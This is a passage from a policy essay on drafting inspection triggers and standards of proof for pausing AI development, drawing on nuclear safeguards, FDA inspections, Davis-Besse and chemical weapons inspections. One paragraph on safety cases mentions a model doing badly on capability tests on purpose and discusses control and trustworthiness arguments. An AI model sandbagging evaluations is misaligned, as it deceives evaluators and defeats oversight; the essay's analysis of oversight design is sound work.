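A free-standing duty is weak because a developer can pay the fine and keep training. If another month of training is worth $50 million to the developer, a $1 million fine for withholding a test is too small to deter it. The duty is still worth having because it gives employees something definite to report and applies before anyone has accused the developer of anything. But it should be used alongside a deeming clause, since it can't replace one.

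### Nuclear safeguards: "not able to verify"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not turning their nuclear material into bombs. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for its agreements with those countries. Under paragraph 19, the agency's Board of Governors can act once it concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

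Because of the double negative, the Board does not have to find that a country has diverted anything, or even that the country is at fault. An IAEA explanation of the system describes the inability as arising from "technical or other circumstances". Once the Board has made the finding, it may report the country to the UN Security Council.

The template also prevents two kinds of delay. Under paragraph 18, the Board can demand urgent action even during a formal dispute. Paragraph 22 sends most disputes to arbitration but exempts findings under paragraph 19. In return, the Board must give the country "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Someone drafting AI emergency triggers could borrow all of this with few changes.

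North Korea tested the wording within a year of its agreement taking effect. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea told inspectors it had separated plutonium from spent fuel in a single campaign in 1990. By July 1992 the inspectors' samples contradicted this, because the plutonium and the waste did not match each other or the declared history of the fuel. The inspectors wanted to examine two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste. On a brief visit to one in September, they had seen part of what looked like a one-storey building, but they later learned that it had a level below ground. North Korea replied that the sites were military and complained that the agency was using information from a third party.

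The agency formally requested access on 9 February 1993. On 25 February the Board declared access essential and urgent, and asked for a report within a month. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the Board found that North Korea was in breach of its agreement and, separately, that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. Inspectors could not say whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, but neither finding depended on the amount.

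So the trigger worked, but not much happened afterwards. The Security Council urged North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. A deal in 1994 froze the country's plutonium production for some years. In February 2003 the Board reported the same two failings again, in a resolution reproduced by the Acronym Institute. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

The Iranian case is still open. In June 2025 the IAEA Board adopted *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which again kept the two findings separate. The finding of non-compliance rested on years of unsatisfactory answers about uranium traces at undeclared sites. The resolution also set a proper release condition. It listed what Iran had to supply, including credible explanations, the current location of the material and access for sampling, and stated that the Board would no longer need to act once these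 were supplied and verified. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that 19 of the Board's 35 members voted for the resolution.

Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, as DW reported, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since. When the Board passed another resolution that November, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In June 2026 the Board repeated its finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, but still put off the formal report to the Security Council (IAEA, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*). UN sanctions had returned in September 2025, but through a separate procedure attached to the 2015 nuclear deal.

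By November 2026, Iran had still not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, and the quarter's only inspections had been at an undamaged power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan last year, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

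Much of this weakness arises because the Board "may" report a country it cannot verify but does not have to, so each case turns into a negotiation among 35 governments. Pierre Goldschmidt, who once ran the agency's safeguards department, complained of uneven treatment in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), asking why the Board had not reported South Korea and Egypt to the Security Council after their cases of 2004 and 2005. A pause agreement should therefore make at least its first consequence automatic.

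Hardware could in principle make refusal count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide limit on large training runs. Its tools include offline licensing, in which a chip needs a regularly renewed licence to keep running at full power. If a developer refused inspection and nobody renewed the licence, the chips would slow down or stop without a vote. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their hardware mechanisms are not ready for use.

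When North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, the agency replied that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the withdrawal took effect three months later. Three months may be long enough to finish training a model, so a pause agreement also needs a longer notice period, or a rule that treats notice of withdrawal during an inspection dispute as a refusal.

### Drug factories that turn inspectors away

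The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot prove that a factory it has never seen makes bad medicine, but since 2012 it has not had to. American law treats a drug as "adulterated" if the owner of the factory "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". This puts the drug in the same legal category as a contaminated one, even if it is flawless. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

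FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) lists tricks that the agency has met or expects to meet. A factory might leave the inspector in a conference room without the documents, or send the staff home and say that nothing is in production. It might hand over a spreadsheet with columns missing, or black out passages that inspectors have a right to read. Failing to answer messages also counts. An AI clause meant to anticipate a developer's tricks could adopt much of this list as it stands and add items such as a test account with the model's tools switched off.

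The guidance also gives examples of acceptable explanations. Records may be stored elsewhere, need translating, or be so numerous that copying them takes time. A factory can keep an inspector out of a sterile area until the inspector puts on the right clothing. The guidance is not legally binding, but it lets an honest manufacturer know beforehand which explanations will be accepted.

Refusing an inspection is also an offence in itself under the U.S. Code, so American drug law combines a deeming clause with a separate duty to allow inspections. A company with a good explanation may avoid the deeming clause and still have breached that duty.

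For foreign manufacturers the main sanction is at the border, where officials can hold every shipment without testing it. FDA's *Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical Co., Ltd* (2026), a warning letter to a Chinese manufacturer, gives the dates in one case:

1. On 20 January 2026 the FDA emailed the company and its American agent a request for records. Nobody replied.
2. It asked again on 4 February. The agent requested an extension to 5 March, and the FDA allowed one to 17 February.
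3. That date passed. On 2 March the FDA sent a written request, and the shipper confirmed delivery.
4. On 3 June the FDA put all the company's drugs on the list for detention at the border.

The FDA needed only to write in its letter that it had "no indication of the level of quality assurance" at the factory. The letter does not accuse the company of making a bad product. But the process took four and a half months from the first email, and the company could ship drugs for most of that time.

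The FDA uses this power regularly. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 22 warning letters that followed requests for records in the 2025 fiscal year. In all but two of the letters, the FDA stated that the company was on an import alert. One of the exceptions went to a company in Puerto Rico, which had no imports to block. Another four companies had turned inspectors away or restricted what they saw. These figures don't show how many factories let inspectors in because they feared the rule, which would be the best measure of its success.

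Under the FDA's import alert (2026), a company that refused an inspection should generally remain on the detention list until the agency has completed one. This keeps the sanction proportionate, since a company that was merely disorganised can end it by letting inspectors in.

American food law also covers cases where a manufacturer is willing to be inspected but its government refuses. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *FDA Guidance on Refusal of Inspection by Foreign Food Establishments or Governments*, food cannot enter the United States if either the foreign establishment or its government refuses an inspection. This seems hard on a willing company, but exempting such companies would let any government shield its exporters by forbidding them to cooperate.

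### Delisting: punishing the company to move its government

American securities law relied on the same idea in a dispute with China. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities restricted its inspections of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets, so American investors relied on audits that no American regulator could fully check.

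The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if a foreign authority's position prevented the oversight board from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Nobody had to find fraud, and the ban was mandatory, unlike a report under paragraph 19.

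In December 2021 the oversight board formally found that it could not carry out full inspections in either place. During 2022 the commission named more than 170 companies at risk, while Congress worked on a bill to shorten the three years to two. In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the oversight board choose which firms and audits to inspect and see the complete working papers. More than 30 inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong. On 15 December the oversight board declared that it had full access and withdrew its finding.

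The published inspection reports covered eight audits by two firms and identified serious deficiencies in seven. The oversight board said high deficiency rates are common on a first inspection, so this is weak evidence that China had been protecting bad auditors in particular. It does show that investors had been missing useful information.

The threat was probably the main reason for the agreement, since years of talks without a deadline had produced little. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing costs and low trading volumes. If their audit files were among the most sensitive, the inspectors gained access only after those files had left their jurisdiction. An AI developer could do something similar by moving its most advanced project to an affiliate that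 the clause does not cover, so the duty to submit to inspection should survive any such transfer.

The design also works only if the party values what it stands to lose. Chinese companies wanted American capital, and Beijing wanted them to have it. A developer that sells nothing in a country will not mind losing its licence there.

### Late accounts and the investors who pounced

Lenders have a problem much like the regulator's, because the borrower knows first when it is in trouble. Loan and bond contracts therefore contain covenants, promises that bind the borrower while it owes money. One common covenant requires the borrower to deliver accounts by a fixed date. If it misses the date, it has a further period to deliver them, often 60 days from a notice. After that, the lenders can declare a default and demand full repayment at once, without having to show that the borrower is short of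 cash.

In 2006 many American companies were investigating whether they had backdated share options for their executives, and they could not finish their accounts until they knew. Most could pay their debts, but some hedge funds bought the companies' bonds and sent default notices over the late accounts.

The funds had a financial motive to force early repayment, as an invented example shows. A bond promises to repay $1,000 in 2026, but interest rates have risen since the company issued it, so in 2006 it trades at $900. A fund that buys it and forces immediate repayment makes $100, even if it never worried about the company's finances. A company that could not raise the money quickly would have to pay the bondholders to withdraw the notice. BearingPoint, a consulting company whose accounts were late, lost in a New York court in September 2006 and then agreed to pay higher interest.

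Other companies won, including UnitedHealth, an insurer. Their contracts required them to send the bondholders' trustee copies of their reports within 15 days of filing them with the regulator. Judges held that a company that hadn't filed a report didn't have to send one. Many AI reporting duties could fail for the same reason. Requiring a developer to "share the results of its evaluations" doesn't require it to run any, so the clause should name the test and the date.

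The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who studied hedge fund campaigns of this kind in 2009, pointed out that bondholders had long enforced their rights too little, and the hedge funds made the covenants matter by enforcing them. But if a clause can be triggered on a technicality, anyone who profits from triggering it can exploit it. An AI developer's rivals should therefore be able to pass information to an inspector but not declare the default themselves.

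In many later bond contracts, the bondholders' only remedy for late reports during roughly the first six months of a delay is extra interest, often a quarter or half of a percentage point. The borrower still has a reason to hurry, but the fund can't collect its $100 during that period.

### How much silence reveals

Economists have a simple model of what an observer should conclude when someone with evidence keeps quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of it in 1981. A seller knows the quality of a product and can either prove it or stay silent, but cannot fake the proof. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

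If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume average quality, 0.5. Sellers above 0.5 would then benefit from proving their quality. The remaining silent sellers would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would speak up as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst sellers are silent and buyers treat silence as proof of the worst quality.

In practice, silence is less revealing because some sellers have no proof to offer. Ronald Dye added this possibility in 1985 with a model in which a party holds evidence with probability *p*, and a party without evidence cannot prove that it has none. For an AI trigger, the party is a developer, quality is how safe its model is, and the observer is the decider.

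Developers with good evidence will show it and developers with bad evidence will not, so there must be a cut-off, *t*. A developer exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, which means that *t* has to equal the average quality of everyone who is silent. The silent developers come in two groups:

- A share 1 − *p* have no evidence. Their average quality is ½, the same as everyone's.
- A share *pt* have evidence and are hiding it, since a fraction *t* of the evidence holders fall below the cut-off. Their average quality is *t*/2.

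Weighting each group's average by its size gives

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

Multiplying both sides by the bottom line and collecting terms gives

(*p*/2)*t*² + (1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is *t* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that a developer holds evidence (*p*) | Evidence holders who stay silent | Share of all developers who are silent | Share of silent developers with no evidence |
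|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The worst 41% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.9 | The worst 24% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.99 | The worst 9% | 10% | 10% |

(The last two columns match because both equal √(1 − *p*).)

When only half of developers have evidence, silence means very little. The silent ones average 0.41, a little below the overall average of 0.5, and most of them have no evidence to hide. When 99% have evidence, the silent ones average 0.09, and nine out of ten are hiding it.

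A drafter can raise *p* with record-keeping duties. If the developer must run a named test every month and file the results with an outside custodian, "we don't have that information" is no longer believable. Without such a duty, a developer can lower *p* on purpose by not testing. This duty therefore has to take effect well before the clause that penalises silence.

The same arithmetic shows how many safe models a deeming clause would halt. Suppose that 10 models in 100 are dangerous, that developers of dangerous and safe models are equally likely to hold evidence, and that the clause halts every model whose developer cannot show it is safe. The clause then stops all ten dangerous models, along with every safe model whose developer has no evidence. That is 45 safe models if *p* is 0.5, nine if *p* is 0.9, and about one if *p* is 0.99. A deeming clause looks well justified if *p* is 0.99,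 but it is hard to defend if *p* is 0.5, when an adverse inference that the decider can weigh would be fairer.

The model assumes that nobody can forge evidence, so the clause needs heavy penalties for falsification. It also assumes that observers draw the right conclusion from silence, and people often don't. In experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. The guessers were too generous to silent players, so those players hid more numbers than the theory predicts. Busy officials facing a likeable company may well make the same mistake. A deeming clause prevents it by fixing the conclusion in advance.

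### Iraq: when the missing evidence did not exist

Iraq is the case that should worry a drafter most. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection. Iraq deceived the inspectors for years, and they left in 1998. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit "a currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions, and failure to cooperate, would be a "further material breach".

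Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages in December without explaining what had happened to many of the weapons it once had. One Iraqi air force document implied that the country had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had told inspectors, which left some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, warned the Council in February 2003 that "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he could not rule it out. The American and British governments treated the gaps, along with intelligence that turned out to be wrong, as signs of hidden stockpiles, and they invaded in March.

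The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only a few old chemical shells. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, but secretly, without inspectors and with poor records. Eleven years later it could not prove the destruction, because much of the evidence had never been created.

Iraq also had reasons not to be fully open. Saddam Hussein told his American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the consequences of keeping inspectors out. The Survey Group later found that some Iraqi scientists had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and were afraid to admit it.

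Both facts make the disclosure model fail. The inspectors' critics in Washington assumed that a bureaucratic state must have kept records, so they put *p* close to 1 when it was much lower. The model also assumes only one audience, but Saddam wanted the Security Council to think he had no weapons and Iran to think he might. A developer might similarly want regulators to believe that its unreleased AI model is modest while hinting to investors that it is extraordinary.

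The American government had other motives for the invasion, so it would be unfair to blame the clause for it. The clause also got inspectors back into Iraq, where they carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and were supervising the destruction of banned missiles when they had to leave. The next step could have been more inspections. Instead, the finding that evidence was missing became an argument for a war, which nobody could undo when the inference proved false.

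The resolution was also unclear about who would decide. When the Council adopted it, the American ambassador said it contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force. Four months later, the American and British governments held that they needed no further vote, but several other members strongly disagreed. The drafters had left the point vague to get all fifteen votes.

For AI, the closest parallel is a developer that says it deleted a dangerous model before anyone asked. Nobody can inspect a deleted model, and the company's word is weak evidence. A clause should require an outsider to witness any deletion while an inquiry is open. For earlier deletions, it should give the developer another way to satisfy the decider, such as staff interviews and a search of the developer's storage. Otherwise an innocent developer may face a release condition it can never meet.

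### Honest reasons for silence

Developers will most often cite trade secrets. The concern is sometimes sincere, since a test report can reveal how a company trained its model. It can justify controlling who reads the evidence and where, but it seldom justifies withholding it from everyone. Under the IAEA template, inspectors can examine sensitive designs on the country's premises without taking them away, and the agency must keep what it learns confidential. Inspectors could similarly test an AI model on the developer's computers and take away only the answer to the question in the clause.

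Security is a harder objection. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran's ambassador told the IAEA's Board in November 2026 that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect. A country that has just been bombed would understandably hesitate to tell foreigners where its uranium is, but the uranium is still missing. In 1993 the IAEA offered North Korea arrangements to ease its military worries, provided that they did not make the inspection less effective. That condition is the right test, and it would let a developer who fears that spies will steal its model weights require vetted inspectors and a guarded room, but not exclude the model from the inspection.

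The parties should settle these details beforehand, including who the inspectors will be. The IAEA template lets a country object to a particular inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated objections impede inspections, the matter goes to the agency's Board. An AI developer could fairly reject an evaluator who used to work for its main rival, but it would not be fair to reject five evaluators in a row.

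Some developers will honestly not know the answer. A cure period gives them time to run the missing test, and it should be about as long as the test takes. The FDA's reply to the Chinese company's agent is a good model, since it granted a shorter extension than the agent wanted. A developer that claims to have no results should also have to name a senior employee who will certify this in writing. If a result turns up later, the regulator can pursue the developer for a false statement, which is much easier to prove than a dangerous capability.

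Even with these protections, the clause will catch some innocent developers, so the first consequence should be survivable and reversible. The restrictions from the layered trigger can be reused here. A missed deadline would bar the disputed model from AI research, another two weeks of silence would halt its training, and only a long refusal would put the licence at risk. Each step should take effect automatically on a set date and end when an inspector has completed the test. If each step needed a new vote, the developer could lobby against it, as Iran has managed to do with the report to the Security Council.

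## Setting the standard of proof and the rule during a dispute

A high standard of proof helps whoever holds the evidence. Suppose ten documents in a developer's files would together show that its model can automate AI research, and an inspector has obtained three of them from a former employee. Those three may be enough if the decider can act on reasonable suspicion, so the developer gains little by hiding the other seven. But if the decider needs clear proof, hiding them is enough to prevent action.

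The standard of proof matters most while the dispute is open, because the developer must either continue or pause training in the meantime. In 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose the wrong standard and the wrong interim rule for a reactor that was in much worse condition than anyone outside the plant knew.

### Davis-Besse: proof that only a shutdown could supply

The reactor at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio had a steel lid about six inches thick, with 69 nozzles through which control rods passed. The cooling water underneath contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel, so a thin stainless lining protected the inside of the lid. In early 2001 another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure could shoot the nozzle out, and the reactor would lose its cooling water through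 the hole.

That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the dozen plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection meant shutting down the reactor. By mid-November only Davis-Besse had not agreed to the deadline. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop on 30 March.

The NRC Inspector General's *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) reports that all six other reactors of the same make had cracked nozzles, and that FirstEnergy's own analysis suggested between one and nine nozzles at Davis-Besse were leaking. FirstEnergy's licence required a shutdown within 30 hours if it found even one such leak. But nobody had seen a leak, because nobody could inspect the nozzles properly while the reactor was running. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this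 a Catch-22, because the NRC thought it needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown but could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down.

The law allowed the NRC to act without proof whenever it lacked "reasonable assurance" that a plant was safe. Its staff drafted a shutdown order on that ground, and the agency's lawyers did not object. The order reached the commissioners on 21 November, but by 29 November the staff had abandoned it.

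One reason was the deadline. The commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December but not on 5 January, and the staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the date for convenience. Around 27 November a senior NRC manager told the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company that an order was coming, and asked what the company could offer instead. By that afternoon FirstEnergy had offered to close the plant by 16 February, run it seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle broke.

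The next day about a dozen NRC staff voted on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, and three chose the order. They then voted on whether a nozzle was likely to break loose before 16 February, and all agreed that it was not. The draft order had rested on FirstEnergy's failure to show that the plant was safe. By the second vote, the staff were asking whether they could foresee an accident, so the burden of proof had moved from the company to the regulator.

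A senior official told the Inspector General that the NRC tried to position itself for "a guaranteed win" in court. There probably would have been no court case. FirstEnergy's president said he had already told the director responsible for the order that the plant would close before the deadline if the NRC's experts were still unconvinced, and that a telephone call would be enough. The director confirmed that the company had offered to close voluntarily.

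Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Five nozzles had cracks, none of them as bad as the staff had feared. Then, on 7 March, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Leaking acid had eaten through the full six inches of steel. Only the stainless lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had "informally established an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof". The commissioners rejected this, and their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame the NRC for corrosion that nobody knew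 about.

He was right that the staff had judged the cracks well. But the NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and its risk estimate left corrosion out. It put the added chance of core damage over the extra seven weeks at about 1 in 200,000. GAO pointed out that even this was ten times the level NRC guidance treated as acceptable when a plant asked to relax its technical rules. NRC (2004) later estimated that the chance of core damage was 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery, after including other defects since found in the plant's safety systems. The order concerned cracks, but the inspection would have exposed the cavity too. Inspectors often find problems they weren't looking for, which is a reason to make access easy to obtain.

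Nobody knows how much the delay worsened the damage. FirstEnergy's first analysis concluded that the cavity had grown over years. In 2007 the NRC learned of a second study, which concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. FirstEnergy had commissioned that study for a dispute with its insurer, so it had money at stake in the result.

FirstEnergy had also misled the regulator. It had sent five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough, and prosecutors alleged that the letters described checks on parts of the lid that nobody could have inspected. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine up to then according to NRC (2006). The Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) announced a further settlement, in which the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had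 knowingly made false statements. The penalty was sensibly based on what the company had earned by delaying the inspection, but it came four years after the delay, too late to protect anyone living near the plant.

### How sure should a decider be?

Any standard of proof trades one kind of mistake against another. Let F be the cost of stopping a harmless model, M the cost of letting a dangerous one continue, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. Stopping is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)F. Continuing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is *p*M. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

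*p*M > (1 − *p*)F,

which rearranges to

*p* > F/(F + M).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, *p**. If a missed danger is 50 times as harmful as a needless stop, *p** is 1/51, or about 2%.

Under the formula, each of the usual legal standards implies how bad a needless stop is compared with a missed danger. "More likely than not" means a threshold of just over 50%, which is right only if the two are equally bad. If "clear evidence" means about 75%, it is right only if a needless stop is three times as bad. Few people who want an emergency trigger believe that, but it is easy to write "clear evidence" into one because the phrase sounds responsible.

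Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so the starting probability that a model is dangerous is 5%. If 40% of developers with dangerous models refuse an outside test, and 10% of those with harmless models do, there will be 20 refusals over dangerous models and 95 over harmless ones. So 20 of the 115 refusals, or about 17%, involve a dangerous model.

A refusal has more than tripled the probability of danger, but five out of six of those who refuse still have harmless models. Whether 17% is enough depends on the costs:

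| Cost of a missed danger, if a needless stop costs 1 | Action threshold | At 5%, before any request | At 17%, after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Continue | Continue |
| 4 | 20% | Continue | Continue |
| 10 | 9% | Continue | Stop |
| 50 | 2% | Stop | Stop |

Under the standards in ordinary use, a developer can refuse and win. The last row has the opposite problem, because with a threshold of 2% the decider should stop every model before asking any questions. But the decider could test the model first. Suppose that a dangerous model passes a good test one time in ten and a harmless one always passes. A pass then cuts the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.5%, well below the threshold. On these numbers, a developer can continue work if its model passes, but not if it refuses the test.

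### Where the numbers break down

The 17% figure depends heavily on how often innocent developers refuse. If 36% of them refused, perhaps to protect trade secrets, the refusals would cover 342 harmless models and 20 dangerous ones. The probability that a model is dangerous after a refusal would then be 5.5%, hardly higher than before anyone asked.

A drafter has some control over this, because the protections for trade secrets and security already described remove most honest reasons for refusing. If only 1% of innocent developers still refused, about two in three refusals would involve danger. The protections therefore make the clause stricter as well as fairer, which is a good argument for legislators who see them as concessions to industry.

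F and M are harder to estimate. Someone who thinks a model could end human life can make M so large that the threshold falls almost to zero and no model could ever run. A developer can raise the threshold by counting in F every delayed medicine and the lead it would lose to a less careful rival.

The rival also affects M, which should include only the harm that stopping would prevent. If a competitor will build a similar model within months, a stop might prevent only a tenth of the harm. M then falls from 50 to 5, and the threshold rises from 2% to 17%, which is almost exactly the estimate after the refusal. A single guess about a competitor can therefore decide the case. This makes a low standard easier to defend in a pause agreement that also binds competitors than in one company's own rules.

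A clause should not specify "2%", because no decider can tell 2% from 4%. The arithmetic is more useful during the negotiations, when the parties don't yet know whose model will be in dispute and can argue about F and M fairly honestly. They can then choose words that fit the answer, such as "reasonable grounds to suspect". The NRC's rules already had suitable words, but its staff applied a stricter standard, so it would help to add what the decider does not have to establish: "The decider need not find that the model has the capability, or that the danger will increase on any particular date."

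### Showing safety instead of proving danger

If a developer must pass a test to continue work, it should have to show that it passed. Many industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators of offshore platforms to submit a safety case, which the regulator must accept before they may operate.

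A safety case for an AI model would start with a limited claim, for example that using the model inside the company for the next six months will not lead to a catastrophe. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument that could support such a claim. A developer could argue that the model is incapable of causing the harm, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent it, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that other AI systems that people have good reason to trust vouch for it.

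For a trigger about automating AI research, the simplest argument to check is that the model can't do the work. The developer might report that outside testers gave the model thirty research tasks, good tools and plenty of time, and that it failed most of them. A reviewer would then look for possible flaws in the test, such as unusually hard tasks or a model that did badly on purpose. If the reviewer finds a flaw that the developer can't resolve, the developer has not met its burden of proof, and nobody has to show that the model is dangerous.

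A safety case requires less than proof that a model is safe. Developers will object that nobody can provide such proof, and Karnofsky largely agreed, but that is an objection only to a clause that requires it. Regulators approve airliners without proof that they will never crash. They ask for good evidence about a particular design under stated conditions and withdraw approval if the evidence changes.

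The objection is partly right. As models improve, the argument from incapability will fail, and the other three arguments are much harder to check. An honest developer may one day be unable to make a convincing case for a model that is in fact harmless, and the clause would then effectively ban that model until the science of testing improves. The parties should consider whether they accept this when they set the standard, because it is the right result with a threshold of 2% but absurd with a threshold of 50%.

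The evidence holder also writes the safety case. FirstEnergy's five letters were effectively a safety case, and they contained false statements. A careless case can be nearly as bad as a dishonest one. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the people who compiled it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

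A reviewer therefore needs the raw records, a test of its own, and enough expertise to understand both. GAO found that the NRC's resident inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about clogged air monitors and boric acid deposits on the reactor lid, but did not recognise what these could mean or fully pass the information on.

### Who may carry on in the meantime

FirstEnergy's reactor kept running and earning money while the company argued with the NRC, so the company had no reason to hurry. A president contesting a loss of power under the Twenty-fifth Amendment does, because the vice president holds that power during the contest. For AI, the rule during a dispute may decide the outcome, because if the dispute takes four months and the training run takes three, the model will be finished before the ruling.

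The simplest remedy is to make the protective measure go ahead unless somebody stops it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does this with challenge inspections. Under Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), any member state can ask for an inspection of any place in another member state, whether or not that state has declared it as a chemical site. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.

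The convention's Executive Council can block the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Since the council has 41 members, 31 of them must vote to stop the inspection, and an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote to let it proceed. The treaty leaves penalties for abusive requests until after the inspection, when the facts are known and the council can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

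Greengarden (2020) explains in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the default changes once the inspectors land. The inspected state can reject the accuser's proposed site boundary and offer another. If they still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches that second boundary, the inspected state's version becomes final. A government that could not stop the inspection could therefore still steer it away from the building that mattered. Anyone who copies the 12-hour rule should check what happens at every later stage if the parties fail to agree.

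### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No state has requested such an inspection in almost thirty years, even though researchers documented hundreds of chemical attacks in Syria after its civil war began. The United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites in April 2018 without first asking for an inspection, and Greengarden argues that they should have asked.

Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser has to give the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. That may be why the United States publicly accused Iran of making chemical weapons in 2000 but never requested an inspection. The accused state may respond with a request of its own. It may also illegally refuse to let the team in, which would show everyone that the system could not enforce its strongest power. China, Iran and Russia have maintained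 that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before requesting an inspection, which the European Union disputes.

*The CWC challenge inspection scheme* notes that requesting a challenge inspection "insinuates suspicion", and diplomats have gentler options. According to UNIDIR (2023), a UN research institute on disarmament, the organisation that runs the convention has responded to a range of lapses with measures including informal clarification and technical help.

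An inspection that finds nothing could leave the accuser worse off. In January 2017, inspectors told Syria that they would visit its Barzah research centre on the 29th. Syria postponed the visit over security concerns, and the team arrived on 25 February, more than five weeks after the notice. The team did not see every area and reported no violation. This was not a challenge inspection, but it shows how an uncooperative host could gain weeks to hide evidence.

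An unused power may still deter cheating, though nobody can measure how much. For an AI clause, the experience suggests that a generous voting rule does little good if the initiator has to publicly accuse a powerful party. Fixed review dates would avoid the need for an accusation, as would an inspectorate that can open a test on its own authority and does so often enough that visits are routine.

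### Snapback: reversing the veto

The UN Security Council reversed a default in a different way in Resolution 2231, which accompanied the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Council lifted its sanctions but let any participant in the deal report that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

Normally, Russia or China could protect Iran by vetoing new sanctions. Under this procedure, known as snapback, sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution.

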